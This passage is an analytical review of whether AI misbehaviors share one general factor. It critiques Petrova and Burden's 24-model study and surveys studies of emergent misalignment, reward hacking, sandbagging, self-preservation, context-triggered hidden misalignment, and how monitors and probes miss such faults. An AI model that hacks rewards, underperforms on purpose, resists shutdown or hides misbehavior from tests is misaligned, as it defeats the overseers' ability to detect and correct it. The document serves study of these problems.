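Petrova and Burden consider their general factor robust because several indicators point to it, including a coefficient alpha of 0.978. In its standardized form, alpha depends only on the number of measures, k, and their average correlation, r:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For 37 behaviors with an average correlation of 0.54, this gives 19.98 ÷ 20.44, or 0.978, the published value. If the average correlation were only 0.20, alpha would still be 7.4 ÷ 8.2, or 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. As with Donovan and Jessor's deviance scale, the high alpha provides no evidence for a single factor beyond what the average correlation already provides.

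The size of the first component is not independent evidence either. If every pair of behaviors correlated at exactly 0.54, the first component would explain 55 percent of the variance, close to the 60.2 percent that Petrova and Burden found. Three of their indicators therefore largely measure the same thing.

Their remaining indicator, parallel analysis, does bear on the number of factors. It compares the components with those that random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. The first component accounted for as much variance as 22.28 behaviors, far above the cutoff of 5.34, and no other component passed. But the cutoff is high because the sample is small, so a real second factor could easily fall below it. For example, if the 37 behaviors formed two groups of about equal size, with correlations of 0.64 within each group and 0.45 between them, the average correlation would be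 0.54, as observed, and the two factors would correlate at 0.70. The second component would then account for only as much variance as about 3.9 behaviors, and parallel analysis would indicate one factor.

To choose between these structures, researchers would have to fit both and compare them, as later studies of adolescents did. Petrova and Burden used only principal components, and their data would hardly support that comparison. With 24 models, a table of correlations among 37 behaviors can have at most 23 independent dimensions, however the behaviors are related. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the sample is too small for the standard checks and call replication with more models essential.

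### Related models, general capability and one judge

The effective sample is smaller than 24 because models from the same company share much of their training. Mistral's three models ranked last, and Anthropic's three were all in the top four. If the 24 models were independent, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.54 would run from about 0.17 to 0.77. With only nine independent cases, one per company, it would run from −0.19 to 0.89. The general factor could largely measure how much each company invests in safety training. Petrova and Burden raise a similar possibility, that developers apply similar training across many objectives.

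General capability could also produce the correlations, if better models identify more of what a situation requires. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, the alignment factor correlated with capability at 0.72. Petrova and Burden point out that this leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained. But with only 19 models, the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.89, so capability could share from a sixth to more than three-quarters of the factor's variance.

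If 0.72 is roughly right, capability does not fully explain why the behaviors correlate. Assuming capability is related to the behaviors only through the general factor, two behaviors that correlate at 0.54 across all models would still correlate at about 0.36 among equally capable models.

Using one judge for every behavior creates the same risk of common-method variance as relying on adolescents' self-reports. A judge biased toward a cautious, polite tone might give a model with that tone better scores on all 37 behaviors. Petrova and Burden checked the judge carefully in other respects. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' average scores on 50 conversations, and at 0.72 and 0.77 with the scores of judges from Google and OpenAI on about 450 conversations. It did not favor Anthropic's models any more than the other judges did.

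These checks show that the judges largely agree on which conversations went well, but not that they distinguish one fault from another. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since Petrova and Burden found that the specific faults noted by the judge and by the human raters overlapped by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. One remedy would be to have one judge score deception and another score privacy, and check whether the scores still correlate across models. The 450 conversations with several judges, about 2 percent of the total, are too few for this.

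### Which way self-preservation points

Self-preservation is the only behavior with a negative loading. Under Petrova and Burden's scoring rules, a high score means little self-preservation. In their example, a user asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed, and an answer that clearly supports human control scores 5. If the same rule applied throughout, the negative loading means that models with better scores on the other behaviors showed slightly more self-preservation. Petrova and Burden read it the opposite way, to mean that models with high general alignment show less self-preserving behavior.

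The loading is too small to support either reading. Among 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 has a confidence interval from about −0.49 to 0.30. Even the strongest negative correlation in the study, −0.26 between self-preservation and rejecting harmful instructions from an operator, could be due to chance. The data suggest that responses to shutdown are largely unrelated to the other behaviors, which limits the scope of the general factor but doesn't show that these responses are negatively related to it.

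### Training one fault and getting others

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an experiment that tested whether changing one behavior in a model changes the rest, which correlations across finished models cannot show. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a smaller set of examples, in this case code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful answers, including some that recommended violence or called for the end of humanity. Broad misbehavior after such narrow training is known as *emergent misalignment*. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

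Most answers remained harmless, so the effect is a change in how often a model misbehaves. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. This suggests that the flawed code spreads misbehavior through what it implies about the assistant that wrote it. In Nadaf's own test with a smaller model, however, the course version produced at least as many misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0 percent) as the plain version (1.8 to 5.2 percent).

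Models can become broadly misaligned without training on harmful examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, reported broad misalignment in models that had learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is checked. This resembles one adolescent misbehavior leading to another more than training on harmful examples does, because the fault arises during ordinary training for a task.

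Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a model on false but harmless mathematics solutions with five degrees of wrongness. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent with the mildest errors to over 60 percent with the worst. After training, the model wrote wrong solutions but still gave the correct ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to this mismatch.

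They then trained the model separately on each of 12 false facts, using two versions of the training data. One version instructed the model to assert the fact, and the other described a world in which the fact was true. The second version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The two sets of training data scored similarly on eight internal measures of traits such as dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the traits visible in the data do not determine how far misbehavior spreads.

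On the second question, these experiments show that training a language model to have one fault can produce others, at least when the training is strong enough. However, they usually combine all misbehavior into one rate, which can rise because all kinds of misbehavior increase together or because only one kind does.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and then trained each again on correct examples. They separately measured how harmful the models' answers were, how often the models chose harmful options when asked what they would prefer to do, and how harmful the models rated themselves. Across 15 versions of the models, these measures correlated at 0.79 to 0.90, which Vaugrante and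 colleagues take as a sign of a shared underlying state.

Correlations this high are not surprising in a sample that mixes untouched models with ones that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. It is like combining 13- and 18-year-olds in one survey of drinking and sex. The averages are more informative (on a scale from 0 to 1, with untouched models close to 0):

| Measure | After wrong trivia | After insecure code | Trivia models after retraining |
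|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Harmful stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

If only one factor changed, the measures should move in fixed proportions. Training on insecure code had a little over half the effect of training on wrong trivia on harmful answers and self-ratings, but only a fifth of the effect on stated intentions. Retraining removed 90 percent of the harmful intentions but only 39 percent of the harmful answers. The scoring explains part of that gap, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question. Even so, a model that stops choosing harmful options on a questionnaire may still give harmful advice.

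### A subspace shared by several domains

Nadaf looked for a common cause inside a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. As the model processes text, its state at each layer is a list of 5,120 numbers. A *direction* is a particular pattern across these numbers, and a *subspace* is the set of patterns formed by combining a few directions.

To find a subspace for character, or *persona*, Nadaf had the model process each answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Since the answer's wording was the same both times, the difference in the model's state reflected only the description of the speaker. He repeated this in four domains, including medicine and code. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 657 times what chance would produce. Subspaces for formal or casual style overlapped even more, at 0.801,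 but most of the shared persona subspace lay outside the one for style.

Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's state throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent of answers to 0, and none of 83 groups of test questions produced a misaligned answer. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5 percent. When he added the persona subspace to an untouched model at increasing strengths, misalignment rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent. A random pattern of equal strength had no effect.

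This is stronger evidence than a correlation between finished models, and the research on adolescents has no equivalent, because no one can remove unconventionality from a teenager and see what remains. But the removal also eliminated the fine-tuned model's tendency to give bad advice in its own training domain, where its score fell from 0.902 to 0, and this makes the result harder to interpret. If the model never learned the narrow fault, there was nothing to spread, and the experiment would not show why narrow faults spread when a model does learn them. Nadaf notes that giving reckless advice in one domain may itself be part of the disposition, which would also explain the drop.

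Adding the subspace avoids this problem. It made the model's answers reckless, but this is less surprising than it looks because Nadaf built the subspace from descriptions of a reckless speaker. The Jessors' finding that tolerance of deviance predicts deviance has a similar weakness. The experiment does show that changing one small part of the model's state is enough to produce misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

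Once the model had learned to misbehave, removing the subspace reduced misalignment by only 36 percent. Either the misalignment also has causes outside the subspace, or removing the subspace is less effective at that stage. The results come from one model, although Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reduced misalignment with the same operation in models of two other sizes. They also found that pushing a model away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent.

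Even taken at face value, the study does not establish one factor. Each domain's subspace has four dimensions and the shared subspace has eight, so the shared one could contain several tendencies that vary separately. Nadaf also measured broad misalignment as a single rate. He could therefore show that the misaligned answers all depended on the shared subspace during training, but not that deception and power-seeking, for example, vary together within it.

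### Several features that each cause misalignment

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found several separate causes of emergent misalignment. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's state down into many thousands of patterns called features, some of which people can interpret. From the features that became more or less active in four models after training on bad medical, legal or security advice, they picked 126 that seemed relevant, such as ones for sarcasm, manipulation or requests to ignore safety rules.

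They then amplified individual features in models that had not received the harmful training. Amplifying 25 of the 126 features produced misaligned answers, with between four and nine such features in each model. The strongest feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent in Google's Gemma 3, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Amplifying randomly chosen features almost never produced misaligned answers.

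In the smaller Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced different forms of misalignment in answer to the same question: fantasies of world domination, rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilization. The features that caused misalignment most strongly were not always the ones whose suppression cured it. In both Gemma 2 and Qwen, suppressing the top feature did not repair the model across all training domains, as it should have if there were only one route to misalignment.

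Most of the effective features nevertheless shared what Vetter and colleagues describe as the pursuit of power and control. This resembles the correlated factors in the later adolescent studies more than a set of unrelated faults. The contrast between the three kinds of answer was observed in examples, not measured. Each misalignment rate is based on only eight questions with 30 answers each. The highest rates are probably somewhat too high, because Vetter and colleagues report the best of several doses.

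### How far the effects depend on the training data

If different bad examples all activate one disposition, they should change a model's state in the same direction. Earlier research had found such a shared direction, with similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, showed that this depends on which training sets one compares. They measured the similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

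| Training sets compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same content written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and the unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

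The direction for medical advice was more similar to the one for odd tastes in music than to the one for the same medical advice written as code. The direction therefore seems to reflect the format of the examples at least as much as their content. This weakens one of Nadaf's arguments for a single structure. He found a similarity of 0.90 among three models trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice, but all three training sets share a format in which people ask for advice and get bad answers.

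Li and colleagues also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on medical advice. Removing the direction taken from that model lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28 percent. If misalignment had a common cause in both models, the second removal should have lowered the rate at least slightly. The test involved only one pair of training sets. Two different directions can also lead to similar misbehavior, so the result is stronger evidence against one shared direction than against one shared pattern of behavior.

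Their own explanation is that misbehavior spreads to questions that resemble the training examples. Before any harmful training, they used the model's internal state to measure the distance between each of 822 test questions and the training examples. The farther away a question was, the less misaligned the answers were after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and training sets. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than switch on a general evil character.

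An observed correlation between two faults may depend as much on the test questions as on the faults themselves. If the tests for deception and for dangerous advice both resemble the training examples, both scores will get worse. With different questions, the same two faults could look independent.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) designed a 3,202-item test that separately measures eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and excessive agreement with the user. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 training sets and excluded test items from the same subject area as the training. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had very different profiles across the eight behaviors.

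Models can have different profiles of misbehavior even if there is a general factor, since each behavior also has specific variance. Profiles that differ systematically with the training are harder to reconcile with one factor. Domingues and colleagues cite an earlier observation that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to make directly harmful recommendations. If there were a single disposition, both groups would be expected to show the same mixture of misbehaviors and differ only in the amount. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some differences between individual profiles may be due to chance.

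Examples from the same bad data can have very different effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5 percent of the examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, while training on another produced 20 percent. A comparison of two kinds of data can therefore be misleading if it uses only one sample of each.

### A bad character or a damaged ability to keep characters apart

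Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose another reason misbehaviors appear together. They argue that harmful training both shifts the assistant toward a darker character and damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them consistent. In Jessor's terms, this damage would be closer to a loss of controls than to a new instigation.

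In one study, researchers had four families of models play 100 characters and answer a morality questionnaire ten times as each. After the models were trained on insecure code, their answers moved to the extremes of the scale. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end rose from 19 to 73 percent. The models' answers also became less repeatable, with a measure of consistency falling by 75 percent on average, but their accuracy on a general knowledge test showed no detectable loss.

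Much of this also happened in the control models, which were trained on secure code. Their consistency fell by 60 percent. GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose to 48 percent after the secure training, yet its alignment score on open questions rose slightly, from 93.2 to 95.7 out of 100. A model's answers can therefore become more extreme and less stable without the model becoming misaligned. Training on insecure code had a larger effect in every model family. Answers that varied often moved by two or more points on the scale after this training, but usually by only one point in the controls.

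Costa and Vicente acknowledge that the collapse account and the persona account are compatible, but a general factor would mean something different under each. If a dark character takes over, as in the persona account, the misbehaviors should be consistent with one another and recur reliably. If the model can no longer maintain a stable character, as in the collapse account, the misbehaviors may increase together only because the same safeguard had been preventing them all, and each may appear in one answer but not the next.

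### Misbehavior that appears only in some contexts

All of these comparisons assume that a test shows how a model generally behaves. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models that misbehave only when certain words or circumstances are present. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' summary, common remedies such as mixing in harmless data or adding good training afterward made models look well behaved on general questions, but the models were still misaligned on questions that resembled the original bad examples.

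Nadaf saw something similar after he removed the persona subspace from part of a misaligned model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The edited model's preference for misaligned answers returned when a particular kind of instruction came before the question.

A factor analysis of models with hidden misalignment would depend on the contexts it covered. Such a model would score well on every behavior when asked ordinary questions, but might score badly on several at once when the questions were close to its training. If a study used more of the second kind of question for some behaviors than for others, the behaviors could seem to separate into factors that reflect only the choice of questions. Adolescent surveys have a milder version of this problem, since a boy who drinks only at parties and is truant only with one friend still gets a single score for each behavior.

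## What one syndrome or several factors would imply for language models

A company that catches its language model deceiving users must decide whether to train against deception alone or also correct other faults one by one, whether to build one automatic monitor or several, and how many behaviors to test before release. It must also judge what the deception suggests about faults it has not tested for. The right choices depend on how misbehaviors in models are related. Experiments have not yet settled that question, but the equations of factor analysis can show what each possible structure would imply.

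### Three structures and four decisions

Every misbehavior might have a loading of 0.8 on one strong factor, so that any two correlate at 0.64. Or there might be two kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users and helping with harmful requests, each with loadings of 0.8 on its own factor, and the two factors might correlate at only 0.3. Two misbehaviors of the same kind would then correlate at 0.64, and two of different kinds at 0.19. Or every misbehavior might have a loading of 0.5 on a general factor, with the other 75 percent of its variance specific to it, so that any two correlate at 0.25.

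The table compares these cases. Its entries are deductions from invented loadings, and no one has tested them on language models.

| Decision | One strong factor | Two weakly correlated factors | General factor with large specific parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does correcting one misbehavior correct others? | Yes, if the training changes the factor | Probably only those of the same kind | Only if the training changes the general factor; most of each fault can change alone |
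| Is one monitor enough? | No, but it catches about 50% of the worst cases | It catches about 50% for one kind and 12% for the other | It catches about 24% |
| How many behaviors must an audit sample? | About 5 | About 5 of each kind | About 27 |
| How far below average is a model on an untested behavior if it is 2 standard deviations below on a tested one? | 1.3 | 1.3 for the same kind, 0.4 for the other | 0.5 |

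The ideal monitor in the table measures a factor without error and flags the 5 percent of models with the worst values. Each percentage is the share of the worst 5 percent of models for a given misbehavior that the monitor would find if all scores followed a bell curve. Even with one strong factor, it would miss half of these models, because 36 percent of the variance in each misbehavior is not explained by the factor.

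The size of the audit follows from the formula for alpha. If behaviors correlate at r on average, their combined score shares 90 percent of its variance with the factor when:

number of behaviors = 9 × (1 − r) ÷ r

Petrova and Burden found an average correlation of 0.54, at which an audit would need about eight behaviors. They suggest that future evaluations could use a few well-chosen behaviors as proxies for the rest. But Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between alignment tests across OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. At that correlation, an audit would need about 75 tests.

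The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Petrova and Burden used one judge and one format for everything, which may have inflated their correlations. Jagadeesh and colleagues used tests with different formats and graders, but they tested only one company's models, which probably differ less from one another than models from nine companies do. Their tests still had something in common, since the first principal component explained 28.2 percent of the variance, compared with 15 to 21 percent in randomly shuffled data.

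Even a good estimate of the general factor can predict some behaviors poorly. With an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviors, perfect knowledge of the factor would still leave 46 percent of the variance in a typical behavior unexplained. A company should therefore test directly for any dangerous fault, even when a model does well on proxies. Proxies may also become less predictive once developers train on them, because a model can improve on the tested behaviors without changing on the others.

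The answers to these questions depend on the size of the loadings as well as the number of factors. A one-factor model fits perfectly whether all the loadings are 0.8 or all are 0.5, but the audit needs about five behaviors if they are 0.8 and 27 if they are 0.5.

### Predicting one fault from another

Petrova and Burden's figures also show how much one fault reveals about another. If two behaviors are related by a straight line, then:

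expected score on behavior 2 = correlation × score on behavior 1

If two behaviors correlate at 0.54, a model that is two standard deviations worse than average on one should be about 1.1 standard deviations worse than average on the other.

For two particular behaviors, the product of their loadings can replace the average correlation. The loading is 0.963 for avoiding strategic deception and 0.232 for not underperforming on purpose. Their product is 0.22, so a model two standard deviations worse than average on deception should be only about 0.45 standard deviations worse than average on deliberate underperformance.

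This calculation assumes that the new model resembles the 24 that Petrova and Burden tested, and that a single factor accounts for the correlation. It also treats loadings on a principal component as factor loadings, although they tend to be somewhat higher because a component absorbs some specific variance.

Individual models can be far from the expected value. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.54, about one in ten models this bad on the first behavior will be better than average on the second. If the correlation is 0.22, about one in three will be. The interval around the 0.54 estimate is wide (0.17 to 0.77), so the expected shortfall could be between 0.3 and 1.5 standard deviations.

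The same gap in standard deviations can also mean a large or a trivial difference in conduct, depending on the behavior. Scores for deliberate underperformance cluster around an average of 4.83 out of 5, so a model 0.45 standard deviations below average behaves only slightly worse. Scores for strategic deception average 2.96 and differ by more than 3.6 points between the best and worst models, so the same gap there is a larger difference in conduct.

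One bad answer is weaker evidence than it would seem from any of these figures, because Petrova and Burden's scores average about 24 conversations per behavior. A fault is even weaker evidence if auditors found it by searching for the model's worst behavior, because the worst of many results is usually due more to specific causes and bad luck than a typical result is.

### How good and bad training can spread

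If a model's behavioral tendencies are linked, training good behavior in one area should improve its behavior in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with training on health conversations that rewarded beneficial behavior. A comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, as was one decline. On impossible programming tasks, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 0.136 for the other model.

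This is good evidence that conduct learned in one domain carries over to others, but weaker evidence that one kind of good conduct produces another. Jagadeesh and colleagues' wider training program rewards 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. If training on the health conversations also rewarded truthfulness, a gain in truthfulness outside health could come directly from that reward. To test for entanglement, researchers would reward truthfulness alone and check whether the model also became better at, say, protecting private data.

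The same entanglement can spread a narrow fault, as the experiments with insecure code and false facts suggest. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when he divided it among four domains. The increase was larger than he could explain by adding the effects of training on each domain separately or by the greater variety of the data.

Training on harmless material can have side effects too. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers induced one trait in a model and measured others. The other traits also changed, but much of the change did not depend on which trait the researchers had chosen. One model tended to drift back toward its state before assistant training, and this drift alone predicted many of the side effects. Without a comparison that accounts for drift, researchers could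 mistake it for a shared disposition.

The side effects were also asymmetric. When researchers trained models on example answers, the effect of trait A on trait B only weakly predicted the effect of B on A (a rank correlation of 0.18). With reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56. A single disposition should connect two traits in both directions, so it can hardly explain all the side effects of training on examples. The paper recommends repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

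Monitoring would be easiest if a model's problem behaviors shared one disposition. OpenAI found an internal pattern that makes a model less aligned when strengthened and more aligned when weakened, and suggests using such patterns as an early warning during training. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that warnings can fail when the training data looks harmless. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2 percent of the examples in any of their false-fact datasets, but 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

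An internal probe worked better. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used it to estimate how strongly a model still represented the true fact after training on the false one. Excluding one outlier, this estimate correlated at 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions and at 0.77 on another. A company that monitored only for harmful content would have missed a risk that such a probe could detect.

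### Correlation across models and coupling within one

Correlations across finished models may reflect only how much each developer invests in safety. If investment correlates at about 0.73 with each behavior, the behaviors will correlate at about 0.53 with one another (0.73 × 0.73), even if improving one never improves another.

Petrova and Burden's ranking fits this explanation. Closed models averaged 4.05 out of 5, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 3.41. Petrova and Burden think the likely reason is that the large laboratories invest more in safety training. OpenAI's open-weight model came seventh of 24, so who trained a model may matter more than whether it is open.

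Psychologists have long struggled with the same problem in people. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives the example that faster people are often more accurate than slower people, but a person who tries to respond faster makes more mistakes. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a similar result for fear and avoidance, which correlated positively across people. Over time, however, some individuals showed no correlation, and a few were less likely to avoid a situation when they were afraid.

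According to *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, a common reason for such divergence is that two performances depend on the same resource. People with more of it do better at both. The same could be true of developers. A company with a large safety team can reduce both deception and privacy leaks, but the weeks that team spends working on deception leave less time for privacy.

Training experiments show a comparable pattern. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models after different kinds of training. Safety fell as helpfulness rose, and a straight line explained 77 percent of the variation. Yet some of the models that supplied training data scored high on both, so the trade-off is avoidable. Someone who looked only at those models might have expected training for one to improve the other.

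Researchers in psychology also disagree about whether a factor found across individuals can be a cause within one of them. *The theoretical status of latent variables* (2003) defended a causal reading of standard factor models only for differences between people. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, discusses Weinberger's objection that an unobserved variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within a subject. Whichever view is right, a factor analysis of finished language models cannot show what further training will do to one of them.

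The company's four decisions therefore need different kinds of evidence. Correlations across models are enough to choose the size of an audit or predict an untested fault, as long as the new model resembles those already tested. To know whether correcting one fault will also correct others, the company needs evidence that the faults are linked within the model. A monitor that watches a single model depends on which behaviors vary together across that model's own conversations. Petrova and Burden's data therefore give some support to their proposal to use a few behaviors as proxies, but very little to their suggestion that training on one property may transfer to others.

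Clustering across models and coupling within a model can occur in any combination:

| Across finished models | Within one model | Possible explanation | Result of training one behavior in a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults cluster | Coupled | A shared disposition, or some faults lead to others | Other behaviors change too |
| Faults cluster | Not coupled | Some developers invest more and correct each fault separately | Only the trained behavior changes |
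| Faults do not cluster | Coupled | A shared disposition exists, but models differ little in it | Other behaviors change too |
| Faults do not cluster | Not coupled | Each fault has its own causes | Only the trained behavior changes |

An experiment to distinguish one syndrome from several factors would have two parts. Researchers would first measure many finished models from different developers, with a separate judge for each behavior, to see whether the faults tend to occur together. They would then make copies of one model, train each copy to improve a single behavior, and measure all the others. One more copy would receive an equal amount of unrelated training, to show how much the behaviors change with any training. Ten behaviors would require 11 copies, and researchers would have to repeat this part with models from several companies.

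The second part would also help distinguish a shared disposition from faults that lead to one another. If every copy improves through one disposition, the behaviors should improve in the same proportions whichever one the researchers trained. If better honesty reduces manipulation but less manipulation does not improve honesty, the proportions will differ. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results suggest some coupling despite weak clustering, although they trained across domains rather than on one behavior at a time.

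### What human personality research adds

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) draws directly on research into antisocial people. The "dark triad" consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Psychologists think these traits share a core tendency to pursue one's own advantage while disregarding or accepting harm to others.

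Lulla and colleagues first tested 318 people. They then fine-tuned seven language models on personality questionnaires, answered as someone with an extreme level of one trait would answer them. The smallest set had only 36 items. To check the result, they used a different questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average change in each trait, calculated from their published scores:

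| Trait in the training data | Change in Machiavellianism | Change in psychopathy | Change in narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +1.70 | +0.95 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +1.42 | +0.79 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.20 | +1.04 |

Each kind of training raised all three traits. Psychopathy training had about 83 percent of the effect of Machiavellianism training on every trait, which is what a single shared disposition would produce. Narcissism training fits a single disposition less well, because it had 71 to 72 percent of the effect of Machiavellianism training on Machiavellianism and psychopathy but 109 percent on narcissism. This looks like a general factor plus a part specific to narcissism. It also resembles the human results, in which Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than to narcissism.

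The behavioral tests also suggest specific effects. Narcissism training produced the most self-serving lies (1.62 in three trials, compared with 1.03 before training) but the smallest increase in approval of plainly wrong harmful acts. Machiavellianism training produced the fewest lies of the three and the largest increase in approval of such acts, from 22 to 54 percent. But the differences in lying are small compared with the variation between runs. The models had also become poor at following other instructions, so they are an imperfect guide to faults in a usable assistant.

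Training in the opposite direction lowered the average of the three traits from about 2.5 in the unaltered models to 1.89. The traits were therefore coupled in both directions, as expected if they are entangled.

Models may have this structure because they learned from text that people wrote. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to predict the students' answers to six others. The larger models reproduced the correlations among the students' traits but made them stronger. If a model has learned which traits go together in people, training it on one bad trait could also bring out the others that go with it.

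This is a possible mechanism for entanglement and a reason to distrust model judges. A judge that overestimates how closely traits go together might detect deception in one answer and rate the model as more manipulative too. Hsu and colleagues did not test judges, so this is a conjecture, but such a bias would add to the common-method variance in any study that uses a model judge.

### How far the comparison with adolescents goes

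Lulla and colleagues borrow from research on dark personality traits, and Petrova and Burden borrow from research on general intelligence. Applying problem behavior theory to language models means extrapolating from both.

Norms determine what counts as misbehavior in both adolescents and language models. Petrova and Burden chose their 37 behaviors from reported incidents, attempts to provoke faults, theoretical concerns and developers' safety priorities. Writing code that breaks into a server is misbehavior in a consumer assistant but useful work in a tool for security testers, much as the norms for drinking depend on age. In models, as in adolescents, behaviors grouped under one label may have different causes.

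Language models are few and related, so a factor analysis of them is much less reliable than most factor analyses of adolescents. Researchers can make up for this by copying a model, altering one copy, and comparing it with the original.

Models also have no puberty, and when they answer test questions alone, they have no peers and nothing like an unsupervised party. But a model's generation can distort correlations, as age does among adolescents. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. If many faults decline from one generation to the next for separate reasons, they will look related in a sample that mixes old and new models.

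The lessons about measurement apply best to language models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares answers to questionnaire items that describe a trait with answers to items that describe its opposite. An anxious respondent, for example, should agree with items that describe anxiety and disagree with items that describe calm. Differences between people mostly followed this pattern, but differences between models mostly reflected a bias toward one end of the answer scale. A factor analysis of such answers could therefore find a strong common factor unrelated to the models' character.

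Researchers studying language models also need to compare rival factor models, and they face the same problem with three specific factors. If they sort misbehaviors only into deception, harmful help and resistance to oversight, the good fit of a general factor above those three will again prove nothing. They also need to report each behavior's specific variance, because a developer who knows only that a general factor exists cannot tell how much of a dangerous fault it leaves unexplained.

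Jessor's explanation applies much less well to language models. A model might imitate unconventional attitudes, such as tolerance of deviance, but it does not grow up among parents and friends, and it has no adult status to claim. If misbehaviors in models do share a cause, researchers will have to look for that cause in the training data, the rewards and the characters that models learn from human writing.
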